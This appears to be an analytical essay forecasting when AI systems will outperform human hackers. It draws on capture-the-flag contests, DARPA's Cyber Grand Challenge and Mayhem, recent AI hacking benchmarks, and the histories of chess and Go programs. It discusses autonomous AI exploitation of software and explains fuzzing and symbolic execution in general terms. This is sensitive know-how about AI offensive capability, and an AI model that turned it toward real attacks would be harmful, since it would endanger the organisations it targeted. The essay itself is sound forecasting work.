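# Forecasting the automation of hacking from contests between people and machines

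## What a contest between people and machines can say about the future of hacking

Capture the flag (CTF) is a hacking contest in which teams score by breaking into specially prepared software and retrieving hidden strings called flags. The best-known CTF takes place every year at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, and for two decades only people played. In August 2016 a program called Mayhem also competed and finished last of fifteen teams. Mayhem was a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, exploits and repairs software flaws without human help.

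Mayhem's last-place finish was consistent with machines being decades behind people, or only a few years. Mike Walker, who ran the machine-hacking programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, made a comparison with chess. By his dates, 26 years separated the first US computer chess championship from Deep Blue's breakthrough, according to The Register's *Game over, security researchers* (2016). The security writer Bruce Schneier guessed that machines would need about a decade. Five years later, he had "no idea" whether the guess was still on track, he wrote in *Robot Hacking Games* (2022). The contest's organisers, LegitBS (2016), noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during play, so the gap to the weakest finalists was small.

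Machines have since become much better at hacking. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attacks that take many steps. It does not pit machines against people, though, so relating its results to those of a contest takes some argument.

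### What hackers do, and what the contests test

An intruder has to find a flaw in software that the organisation runs, then write an exploit, which is code that reliably takes advantage of the flaw. This usually gives the intruder access to one machine. The intruder then has to move through the network to whatever is worth taking, and stay unnoticed throughout.

CTFs mostly test whether players can find and exploit flaws. *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark built from 40 CTF tasks, acknowledges that a typical task shows one self-contained skill, while real hacking may chain several flaws together. It still considers well-chosen tasks effective proxies for real hacking. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) objects that public benchmarks often leave out the structure of an intrusion: discovering exposed services, gaining a foothold, collecting internal information and spreading to other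 hosts. Stealth gets the least attention, since in most puzzles nobody is watching and a failed attempt loses only time.

How much a contest tests also depends on its format. In the jeopardy format, the more common of the two main ones, teams solve separate puzzles and do not attack one another. Suppose the puzzles are worth 100, 200 and 500 points. A team that solves the two easier ones has 300 points and trails a team that solves only the hardest. Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) explain in *CTF Events*, a survey for the EU's cybersecurity agency, that many organisers also lower a puzzle's value as more teams solve it, including for teams that solved it earlier. If later solutions reduce the 500-point puzzle to 300, the two teams are level, though neither has solved anything new. In the 2016 DEF CON qualifier, DEFKOR and Samurai did tie, on 3,056 points, and LegitBS's *Final Scoreboard*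 (2016) places DEFKOR, whose last solution came about six hours earlier, ahead of Samurai.

In the attack-defence format, which Mayhem played, each team runs the same services, repairs its own and attacks those of the others. CyberArena is a recent version for AI agents (language models that run tools in a loop and act on the results), in which two agents play each other for three rounds. The score has three equal parts: the share of rounds in which an agent captures its opponent's flag, the share in which it keeps its own, and how well its service keeps working. Suppose agent A captures a flag in two rounds and never loses its own, but a bad repair breaks its service for a third of the match. It scores (2/3 + 1 + 2/3) / 3, or about 0.78. Agent B captures nothing, keeps its flag in one round and has a service that always works, so it scores (0 + 1/3 + 1) / 3, or about 0.44. Switching the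 service off to protect the flag doesn't help, because the agent then loses the points for keeping the service working.

A contest's format can change how capable a machine looks. CyberArena's designers found 30 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all solve alone against a passive target, as in a jeopardy contest. When the same tasks came up in attack-defence matches, with an opponent repairing its software, the three models captured the flag only 52%, 37% and 35% of the time, respectively, by the third round. These figures come from *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, and GPT-6 was not among the models tested. The drop is still large enough to show that jeopardy scores do not reliably predict attack-defence performance.

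A single ranking in attack-defence play also hides how teams scored on each part of the contest. At DEF CON in 2018 the team DEFKOR00T won with 940 points to 914 for PPP, Carnegie Mellon University's team. *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018), by the organisers, Order of the Overflow, shows that PPP scored higher on defence and on "king of the hill", where teams compete to hold the lead on a shared problem. DEFKOR00T scored higher only on attack. A machine's overall rank could likewise differ from its rank as an attacker.

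### Ratings, the human range and the crossover

Chess has a better instrument than final standings. An Elo rating is a number estimated from game results that predicts the expected score between two players, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If player a has rating Ra and player b has rating Rb, the expected score of a is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

When a player rated 2500 faces one rated 2300, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 76 points, some of them from draws.

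Real games come close to this. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, a paper for the international chess federation, Milvang (2024) gives the example of a 2500-rated player with the white pieces who wins 69.3% of games against a 2300-rated opponent and draws 17.3%, an expected score of 0.78. White's advantage of moving first probably accounts for some of the difference. Milvang had earlier found, however, that results from 2010 to 2014 did not follow the federation's own table, and in March 2024 the federation compressed its ratings to bring the two back into line. The federation had millions of recorded games to work with, while the DEF CON final happens once a year, with a small field and changing line-ups. CyberArena does produce something like an Elo ranking from 466 matches, but it ranks only AI agents, not people.

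Ratings can also measure the human range, the span of skill from a beginner to the best person in a field. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, puts the range in chess at about 800 to 2882. Taken at face value, the rating formula gives the beginner an expected score of about 1 in 160,000 against the champion. "Human level" therefore covers a very wide range of skill, and a machine can take a long time to cross it.

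The crossover is the date from which machines reliably beat the best people under stated conditions. Hacking contests differ in format, length and permitted tools, so the crossover date for weekend-long jeopardy contests may not apply to attack-defence contests.

### Three inferences in one forecast

Forecasting automated hacking from contests requires three inferences, which can fail for different reasons. The first is from past results to when machines will overtake people in the contest, the second is from the contest to expert work, and the third is from expert work to autonomous operations against real targets.

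A single result such as Mayhem's is little help in predicting when machines will overtake people at hacking, because it shows how they compared at one time but not how fast machines were improving. A second match would have helped, but DARPA never repeated the event, which puzzled Schneier. Mayhem's rank also should not change anyone's estimate much, because it was expected. Before the match, DARPA (2016) quoted Walker as saying that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

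Without a trend, a forecaster falls back on a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. These cases vary widely. According to AI Impacts (2020), machines took about 3 years to get from untrained to trained human performance in image classification, but around 50 to cross the human range in chess. Those periods also start near the bottom of the human range, whereas in 2016 Mayhem already ranked above some finalists at times in the world's leading hacking contest, so it had much less of the range left to cross.

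Methods can also change. None of the systems in DARPA's 2016 contest used modern machine learning, according to Schneier, so extrapolating from their technology would have missed the language models that came later. How people compete can change too. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reported that AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams at a 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box. If the best people all use AI, there may be no unaided champion to compare machines with.

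Another problem in moving from the contest to expert work is that a puzzle is guaranteed to contain a deliberately placed flaw and have a solution, while experts examining real products have no such assurance. The testing company Irregular tried to remove this guarantee in one of the suites described in its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The targets are real, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and the model gets no hint about where to look.

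A machine's score may also mean something different from a person's, because people who win CTFs have generally spent years acquiring skills that carry over to other work. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) warns that a machine can produce "the artefact of competence without the competence itself". Its most concrete example is the Insomni'hack contest, where the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved a file of roughly eight gigabytes, a game on a physical console, and talking the organisers into something in person. Two of those obstacles have little to do with analysing software, so the example is better evidence of limits on what the machines could reach than of any lack of understanding.

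Evidence from defence weakly supports the same conclusion. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) compared two simple defensive programs that detected attacks equally well until the format of the monitoring data changed, after which their results diverged. Because the programs were deterministic, this shows that such a gap can exist, but not how large it is for a frontier model.

Contests can also understate what machines can do. Mayhem finished last at DEF CON, but Brumley (2018) reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that its makers once ran it on all 37,391 programs available in the Debian operating system, more code than any human team could have read, and found 13,875 new bugs.

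Autonomous operations on real networks face people and defensive software, and a mistake can lose the intruder all the access gained so far. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) measured part of this difficulty. AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended ranges, but only 0–55% of the time once the researchers added AI defenders. The exact figures are out of date, because the strongest attacker in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and the models that beat the UK institute's range in December are considerably newer. The drop also applies only to targets with such a defender, which many organisations lack. An operation without human help must also choose its targets and judge when to stop, both of which are set in advance by the rules of a contest.

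If each of the three inferences has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the whole chain has about a 51% chance of holding. The conclusion could still be true if the chain fails, because autonomous attacks on badly defended targets could become common without a machine ever winning at DEF CON.

### Four milestones that headlines run together

"AI beats hackers" can mean at least four things: AI beats the median entrant, beats the best team once, beats the best team reliably, or does so at lower cost than people.

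The median is the easiest threshold to pass, and it can be very low. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that 403 teams registered for a March 2025 contest between AI agents and people, and 158 of them solved at least one challenge. The median registered team therefore solved nothing, and a program that solved a single challenge would have beaten it. The best agent came 20th, which is in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of those that solved a challenge.

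Beating the best team once is harder. At Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, teams using AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. Help Net Security reported that the best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. The AI teams included people, so their results don't show how well a machine would do alone. In 2026 the AI-driven team Veria Labs took first place among 688 teams at another contest, BSidesSF, but a tiebreak decided the order of the 16 teams that, as Shapira points out, shared the maximum score.

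A single victory can also be luck. Under the Elo formula, if draws are impossible, a machine rated 200 points below the best team loses any one meeting with probability 0.76, but has about a 75% chance of winning at least one of five. In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but the top program's rating did not pass the top human's until 2006, according to AI Impacts. A crossover therefore requires the machine to be reliably better, but not to win every time. Even PPP, the most successful team in DEF CON's history, won nine of the thirteen finals from 2013 to 2025 and came second in the other four, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight*.

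Brumley calculated that Mayhem produced working exploits for $21 each in the Debian study, while one of the world's best hackers earned $145,000 in prizes for three. The comparison is unfair, since the hacker's targets were the latest web browsers, but it shows that a machine can be cheap at some hacking tasks long before it is the best at any. Using AI can also be expensive; Macaulay and colleagues mention a team that reportedly spent around $8,000 on AI models during a single European competition in October 2025.

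## How long machines took to pass people in chess, Go and later contests

Chess and Go have the longest records of machines gaining on people, because players' ratings and ranks also work for programs. In both games, machines started at about a beginner's level and eventually beat the world's best player. More recently, AI systems have made much of the same progress in programming and mathematics contests within a few years.

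### Chess from 1957 to 2006

The first complete chess program dates from about 1957, and AI Impacts uses a rough estimate of 800 Elo, a beginner's level, for its strength. To choose a move, a typical chess program tries each legal move, then each reply to it, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions, for example by counting each side's pieces, and works backwards, assuming both players will pick their best move. Newborn (2020), in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess*, estimates that each extra level multiplies the search time by about four, so a computer 1,000 times faster can look only about five levels deeper in the same time.

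In 1967 Mac Hack VI, a program by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, beat a player rated 1500 at a local tournament. Greenblatt believed the program's official rating was 1523, according to a history by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer for ChessBase. That is close to an average player's rating, so machines had gone from beginner to average in about ten years.

In 1970 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, held the first chess tournament solely for programs, in New York, with six entrants. Newborn, one of the organisers, recalls that the audience laughed when one program made the worst possible eighth and ninth moves in its first game. CHESS 3.0, by students at Northwestern University, won all three of its games. Mac Hack, the strongest program of the time, did not take part, partly because Greenblatt preferred human tournaments, which a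 program could enter whenever it was ready. Schaeffer rates the programs of 1970 at roughly 1400.

The ACM repeated the tournament every year until 1994. David Levy, a chess master who commentated on it from 1971, thought the tournaments were the main reason programs kept getting stronger, because programmers shared ideas between rounds. By the end of the 1970s many of the top programs had ratings of about 2000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Middle Game*. Early programmers had hoped to imitate human judgement, but the programs that did best searched millions of positions on faster, more specialised hardware.

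IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached a rating of 2902, above Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating at the time.

Chess programs improved fairly steadily over the whole period. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that they had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, about half of it from hardware. Her later essay, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015), supports that split. She found that each doubling of hardware added 30 to 60 points, or 15 to 30 points a year if computers doubled in speed every two years.

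Progress sometimes came in jumps. Newborn recalled, in an interview that Schaeffer quotes, that programs went from "a weak class A" to almost master level in a year or two once programmers adopted iterative deepening. With this method, a program searches one level deep, then two, then three, and uses each search to decide which moves to examine first in the next. Class A starts at 1800 and master at 2200, so this was a gain of perhaps 300 to 400 points, or six to eight years of average progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump in the top program's rating from 1984 to 2018. It came in 2008 and was worth about four years of progress at the earlier rate, though part of it came from new test hardware.

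### Go from 1968 to 2017

Go players start at about 30 kyu and move down to 1 kyu as they improve. Strong amateurs then move up from 1 dan to 7 dan, and professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. Among amateurs, each rank of difference is worth about one handicap stone, which the weaker player places on the board before play begins.

The methods that worked in chess failed in Go. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) explains that a Go player has around 200 possible moves on a turn, against 37 in chess, and that a game lasts around 300 turns, against 57. A program also needs a way to score the positions it reaches. Counting pieces works well in chess, but the best scoring rules for Go judged positions no better than a beginner would.

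Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, avoids the need for a scoring rule. The program plays many partly random games from the current position to the end and prefers moves that lead to more wins. It also has to decide which moves deserve more simulated games. One common version gives each move this score and explores the move with the highest:

score = W/N + C × √(ln(n)/N)

Here N is the number of simulated games that began with the move, W is the number of those the program won, n is the number of simulated games from the position, and C controls how much the program explores. Suppose the program has simulated 100 games and C is 0.5. It tried move A in 60 games and won 36, so A scores 0.60 + 0.14 = 0.74. It tried move B in only 5 and won 2, so B scores 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88. The program explores B next, because five games are too few to rule it out. More computing power lets it simulate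 more games, so the new programs gained more from faster hardware than the old ones had.

The handicaps that programs needed against strong players fell quickly after 2006, as Gelly and colleagues and the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* record:

| Date | Program | Rank or result |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Albert Zobrist's program | Could just beat a beginner |
| 1973 | Jon Diamond's program | About 20–25 kyu |
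| 2003 | Go++ | Beat a 5-kyu amateur with 9 handicap stones |
| Before tree search | Many Faces of Go | 6 kyu on KGS, an online Go server |
| 2008 | MoGo | Beat an 8-dan professional with 9 stones |
| 2009 | MoGo | Beat a 9-dan professional with 7 stones |
| 2012 | Zen | 6 dan on KGS; beat a 9-dan professional with 4 stones |
| 2013 | Zen | Beat a top professional with 3 stones |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Lost an even match to a 6-dan amateur, but won one game |
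| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 without a handicap |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional, 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 |

A single win with a handicap is weak evidence, since a professional may not take an exhibition game seriously. The KGS ranks are more reliable because they are based on many games. By 2012, Zen was 11 ranks above the last programs without tree search.

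AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combined tree search with neural networks that suggested promising moves and evaluated positions. DeepMind trained the networks first on human games and then on games the program played against itself.

### How AI Impacts counted the years

AI Impacts estimates that machines took about 49 years to cross the human range in chess, from a program rated 800 in 1957 to Rybka in 2006. The 1957 rating comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who does not appear to give a source for it. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, which is hard to believe because Alan Turing did not publish a program that could play a full game until 1951, and he ran it on paper. AI Impacts chose Moravec's figure partly because it makes the human range look narrower and the time to cross it shorter.

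The end date is also open to dispute. AI Impacts' own history of chess treats the 1997 match as the point when machines became superhuman, which would mean the crossing took 40 years. The case for 2006 is that one short match does not prove Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. But that date relies on comparing Rybka's rating, which comes from a Swedish association that tests programs against one another, with Kasparov's, which he earned against people. Elo ratings from separate groups of players are not strictly comparable, and a difference of 51 points is small. The crossing seems to have taken between 40 and 49 years.

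*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives a figure of more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017. The end date is firm. AlphaGo's three wins against Ke Jie in May 2017 do not prove that it was better than him, but in October DeepMind announced a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. Under the Elo formula, the new version would be stronger than Ke Jie as long as the May version could beat him more than 11% of the time. A player with an 11% chance of winning each game would win three in a row about once in 750 attempts.

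The start date is much less certain. Early Go programs rarely played in tournaments, so Grace relied on informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, and by a Go wiki. These show only that programs had passed beginners by 1987, so "more than 30" years is best read as a minimum. If Zobrist's program could beat a beginner in 1968, as the British Go Association reports, Go took 49 years, the same as the longer estimate for chess.

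### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

AlphaGo was much stronger than the other Go programs of its day. In March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol ended, another program, Zen, beat the veteran professional Kobayashi Koichi with three handicap stones, the same handicap it had needed against a top professional in 2013. By that measure, progress had stalled for nearly three years until AlphaGo closed the remaining gap at once.

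The break looks smaller over a longer period. Grace's 2013 study found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A program that started at 6 kyu in 2006 and gained one rank a year would have reached 7 dan, the top of the amateur scale, in 2018. The best professionals are stronger than that, so the trend pointed to a crossover in perhaps the early 2020s, a few years later than AlphaGo achieved it. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated that the crossover would come in four years, and he was off by only one year.

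A large part of AlphaGo's lead over other Go programs came from having more hardware and more staff. Brundage (2016) points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the match with Lee, that the smallest version DeepMind tested used 48 processors and one graphics chip, and was only slightly stronger than Zen and Crazy Stone. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Hardware alone raised the program's rating from around 2200 to well over 3000, from amateur to professional strength. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two working on a rival program that used similar neural networks and had improved by two or three ranks in a few months.

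Brundage therefore doubted that AlphaGo had departed from the trend once its hardware, data and staff were taken into account. This seems right about the underlying methods, but it is little help to a forecaster who has only past results, because nobody outside DeepMind could easily have known in 2014 how much it would spend on Go. Similarly, a forecast about hacking based on years of work by small teams could be badly wrong once a large company starts working on it.

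### The dates that Walker's analogy implies

Before Mayhem faced people at DEF CON, it won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a DARPA hacking contest for programs only. Mike Walker, who ran the contest, told Communications of the ACM that the idea was to start by "giving these machines a league of their own", as the ACM had done for chess in 1970. He hoped that some descendant of these prototypes would eventually compete with the best human hackers.

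Deep Blue beat Kasparov 27 years after the first ACM tournament. (Walker's figure of 26 years probably runs to 1996, when Deep Blue first played Kasparov and lost the match.) If hacking followed the same timetable, a machine would beat the best human team in 2043. Other starting and end points from chess and Go give different dates:

| From | To | Years | Added to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top chess programs rated about 2000, about 1979 | Deep Blue's match, 1997 | About 18 | About 2034 |
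| First all-machine chess tournament, 1970 | Deep Blue's match, 1997 | 27 | 2043 |
| Go programs at beginner level, before 1987 | AlphaGo, 2017 | More than 30 | After 2046 |
| First known all-machine Go tournament, 1984 | AlphaGo, 2017 | 33 | 2049 |
| First all-machine chess tournament, 1970 | Highest rating, 2006 | 36 | 2052 |
| Chess programs at beginner level, 1957 | Highest rating, 2006 | 49 | 2065 |

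The estimates that start from beginner level are the hardest to defend, since Mayhem was far from a beginner.

Even the 1970 comparison probably overestimates the wait. Both tournaments were the first of their kind, but Mayhem was much closer to the best people in its field than the chess programs were in theirs. In 1970 an average player could hold their own against most of the programs. A program as good at chess as Mayhem was at hacking would have been far stronger. It would have finished last in a tournament of fifteen grandmasters, but it would have led some of them along the way.

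A rough calculation shows how much the starting gap matters. Suppose that hacking teams had Elo ratings, and that machines gained 50 points a year, as they did in chess. If Mayhem was 200 points behind the best team in 2016, its expected score against that team would have been about 24%, and it would have caught up by 2020. With a gap of 500 points, its expected score would have been about 5%, and it would catch up by 2026. With a gap of 1,000 points, the figures would be about 0.3% and 2036. Nobody knows which gap is closest to the truth. Schneier's guess of a decade corresponds to a gap of about 500 points.

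No machine won the DEF CON final in 2020, so either the gap was larger than 200 points or progress was slower than in chess. There is good reason to suspect slower progress at first. The chess tournament took place every year for a quarter of a century, and Levy credited those meetings with much of the improvement. The analogy with 1970 assumes a similar series of contests, but DARPA held its contest only once.

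David Brumley, who led the team that built Mayhem, thought the comparison with chess was too optimistic for another reason. In ForAllSecure's *Why CGC Matters to Me*, published shortly before the contest, he wrote that chess had taken more than 30 years and was "orders of magnitude easier than computer security". Even so, he suggested that machines might beat the best people in 20 years, less time than chess took. These views are compatible if he expected faster progress than in chess, or thought that the machines of 2016 started from a higher level.

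### Programming and mathematics contests

Chess and Go programs were each built for one game. The language models that now enter hacking contests can also write code and solve mathematical problems. Programming and mathematics contests are therefore a closer reference class, and progress in them was much faster.

In programming contests, machines went from average to first place in under four years. Li, Choi and colleagues reported in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) that DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked, on average, in the top 54.3% of entrants in contests on the website Codeforces, close to the median. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world final of the ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, while the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming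 contest* (2025). The median Codeforces entrant is much weaker than a typical ICPC finalist, so machines crossed a wide range of skill in that time.

The International Mathematical Olympiad for school students has a similar history. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two of the company's systems together scored 28 points out of 42 in July 2024, one short of a gold medal. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had sessions of four and a half hours. Two years later, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). So did seven of the 666 human contestants, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).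 Because nobody can score above 100%, the olympiad can show that machines have matched the best contestants but not that they have passed them. A jeopardy contest in which several teams solve every puzzle has the same limitation.

These crossings are also short when measured from the same starting point as the older ones. In chess, machines reached the average player's level in 1967, beat the champion 30 years later and passed the top human rating after 39 years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent research project, gives 18 years for limit hold'em (poker with fixed bet sizes), from better-than-average play in 1997 to an effectively unbeatable program in 2015. That may be too long, since a program developed in 2007 beat a team of six professionals. The project gives only two years for image classification, from matching the human error rate of about 5% in 2015 to halving it in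 2017.

If hacking contests follow programming, machines could pass people in the autumn of 2028. That is three and a half years after the March 2025 contest that Shapira describes, in which the best AI agent beat the median registered team. That contest is a better starting point than Mayhem's match because the machines that entered it used the same technology as those that won at programming.

The date best fits jeopardy contests, which resemble the ICPC more closely than attack-defence contests do. It may still be too early or too late. Beating the median team in March 2025 was easier than beating the median Codeforces entrant, so a fairer starting date might be somewhat later. But agents may have been able to beat a median team before anyone entered them in a contest. An ICPC problem also fully describes what the program must do, while a hacking puzzle often leaves the player to work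 out what the software does and where it is weak.

### Problems with using games as a guide

In the few available cases, machines took between 2 and 39 years to go from average to best human performance, depending on the contest and whose estimate is used. Grace estimated in 2015 that machines took about two decades to cross the human range in backgammon, about half as long as in chess. The recent results in programming and mathematics both come from rapid improvement in language models, so they provide less evidence than two independent observations would. But this shared origin makes them more relevant to a forecast about language models that hack.

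An average taken only from tasks on which machines have already passed people is also too short, because it leaves out the unfinished tasks, which are often the slow ones. Suppose that work began on three games in 1970, and that machines needed 30, 50 and 80 years to win them. Someone calculating the average in 2020 would see only the first two and get 40 years, when the true figure is 53. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* includes one unfinished case, the handling of physical objects, where it found machines still below people on most tasks.

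Grace's 2013 report found a related effect among programs that solve logic problems. In recent competitions their performance improved by 5 to 15% a year, while surveys that picked their test problems afterwards showed much faster progress. She recommends giving more weight to problems that people singled out early. Chess and Go both qualify, because people chose them before machines were good at either game. Researchers took up chess in the 1940s, and by 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good was already arguing that Go would be harder for a computer.

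Hacking also keeps changing, unlike a board game. Gelly and colleagues call games "closed micro-worlds with simple rules". A chess program in 2006 faced the same rules as one in 1957, and could use everything programmers had learned in between. Hacking contest organisers write new puzzles each year, and software companies add new protections. These changes make it harder for a machine to build on its past successes, but people have to adapt too. When machines pass people depends on which side adapts faster, and chess and Go provide no evidence about that.

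Fixed rules also let machines practise without people. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, began with only the rules and became stronger than the original AlphaGo after 40 days of playing against itself. This works because a computer can play a game of Go in seconds and tell at the end who has won. In hacking contests, a program can also check automatically whether a flag is correct. But a machine can keep learning from Go games that all start from the same empty board, while a hacker who keeps practising on the same program soon has nothing left to find. Machines that train by attacking software therefore need a steady supply of new software with flaws in it. If AI systems can write good practice targets themselves, this obstacle largely disappears for contests, but it would remain for attacks on real organisations, which no one can reset and attack thousands of times.

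When the method changes, earlier progress can be a misleading guide to later progress. Computer Go changed methods twice, to tree search in 2006 and to neural networks in 2015. The victory over Ke Jie came 11 years after the first change, while the whole history of computer Go up to that point spanned as many as 49 years. For most of the decades before 2006, a good amateur could easily beat the programs, and much of what programmers learned about encoding human Go knowledge was of little use later. Hacking has already had a similar change with the arrival of language models, so a count that starts in 2016 includes years before the machines that now matter existed.

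## The Cyber Grand Challenge and Mayhem's match against human teams

Hacking's nearest counterpart to the 1970 chess tournament was the Cyber Grand Challenge, held in a Las Vegas hotel ballroom on 4 August 2016. Seven cyber reasoning systems played an attack-defence contest against one another, and their makers could not intervene. The next day the winner, Mayhem, began a longer match against 14 human teams at DEF CON. Both sets of scores are easy to misread, because the rules of the all-machine final gave a lot of points to any entrant that left its software alone, and DEF CON built its game on the same platform.

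### The all-machine final

More than a hundred teams tried to qualify, and seven reached the final. Their machines stood on a stage with no outside connection, and a robotic arm carried discs of game data out to the organisers. The game lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event.

The machines attacked and repaired 82 specially written sets of programs, with about 15 in play in a typical round. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. DECREE had no way to store files and only seven system calls, the requests that a program can make of its operating system, while Linux has more than 300. Team Shellphish (2017), which built the third-placed machine, Mechanical Phish, wrote in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest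 possible.

In each round, an entrant received a score for every program in play:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a repair slows or breaks the program. Security is 2 if no opponent exploited the entrant's copy that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rises from 1 to 2 with the share of opponents that the entrant's own exploit worked against. If a program has 95% availability, no opponent exploits it, and the entrant's exploit works against two of the six opponents, the entrant scores 100 × 0.95 × 2 × 1.33, or about 253 out of a possible 400.

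An entrant that installed a repair scored nothing on that program for a round, and its opponents could download the repaired version and look for mistakes. Without an exploit of its own, an entrant earned 200 points a round from a program, or 100 if an opponent had broken into it. Repairing a program before anyone broke into it therefore lost the entrant 200 points and saved 100 for each round of attacks it prevented, so the repair had to prevent more than two rounds of attacks to be worthwhile.

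Alex Rebert, who led Mayhem's team, recalled on Vamosi's *The Hacker Mind Podcast* that the machines exploited fewer than half of the programs. Mayhem repaired only ten. Mechanical Phish tried to repair every program and lost about 17,000 points to downtime. Its makers later calculated that it would have won the contest if it had held back each repair until it had used its own exploit.

### How Mayhem found flaws

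Mayhem combined two ways of searching for inputs that make a program fail. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It is fast, but it often fails to get past checks that require an exact value. Suppose a program fails only when a four-byte number x satisfies 3x + 7 = 1000. A random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Symbolic execution treats x as an unknown, follows the program to the check, and solves the equation to get x = 331.

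The drawback of symbolic execution is that every decision in a program can double the number of paths to consider, so thirty decisions in a row can produce more than a billion. Mayhem's developers reduced the problem by prioritizing paths where the system had already found a programming mistake, even a harmless one, since a serious flaw was more likely nearby. The fuzzer and the symbolic executor also shared useful inputs through a database, according to Defense One's *Artificial Intelligence Just Changed the Future of Information Security* (2016). When the symbolic executor found an input that got past a difficult check, it could pass that input to the fuzzer, which could then quickly search the code beyond.

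By the end of the contest, fuzzing had found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%, according to Brumley. These figures credit only the method that finally exposed each bug. Brumley says the fuzzer often succeeded in code that the symbolic executor had reached first, so the split understates the value of symbolic execution. Measuring each method's contribution properly would require running Mayhem with the other switched off.

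Besides finding crashes, Mayhem had to write exploits that proved it could control a program, write repairs, check that the repaired program still behaved like the original, and decide whether installing a repair was worth the lost points. Its developers had to program each of these abilities, and Mayhem could look only for the kinds of flaw they had designed it to recognise. People could invent new kinds of attack, which Brumley considered one of their main advantages.

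### An entrant that did nothing would have come third

Mayhem won although it stopped working partway through. Its team noticed that it had stopped sending network traffic, but the rules barred them from touching it. Accounts differ on when this happened. Defense One reported that Mayhem was not working for about half the contest, and Team Shellphish says Mayhem captured its last flag in round 49. Fuzyll (2016), a CTF player who analysed DARPA's raw score data, says it did nothing only for about the last 30 rounds.

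Fuzyll used the same data to calculate what an entrant would have scored if it had connected to the game and then done nothing. In each round, it would have received 200 points for every program that nobody exploited and 100 for every program that somebody did. Its total would have been 258,500, enough for third place and $750,000. Team Shellphish made a similar calculation and got 255,678, also enough for third. Their figure is lower because they assumed that once any machine had exploited a program, the idle entrant would keep losing points on it for as long as the program stayed in play.

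The table compares each system's score with Fuzyll's figure and adds Team Shellphish's counts of successful attacks:

| System | Final score | Compared with doing nothing | Flags captured | Program sets exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 | 187 | 11 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 | 214 | 4 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 | 402 | 15 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 | 265 | 6 |
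| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 | 392 | 9 |
| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 | 22 | 2 |
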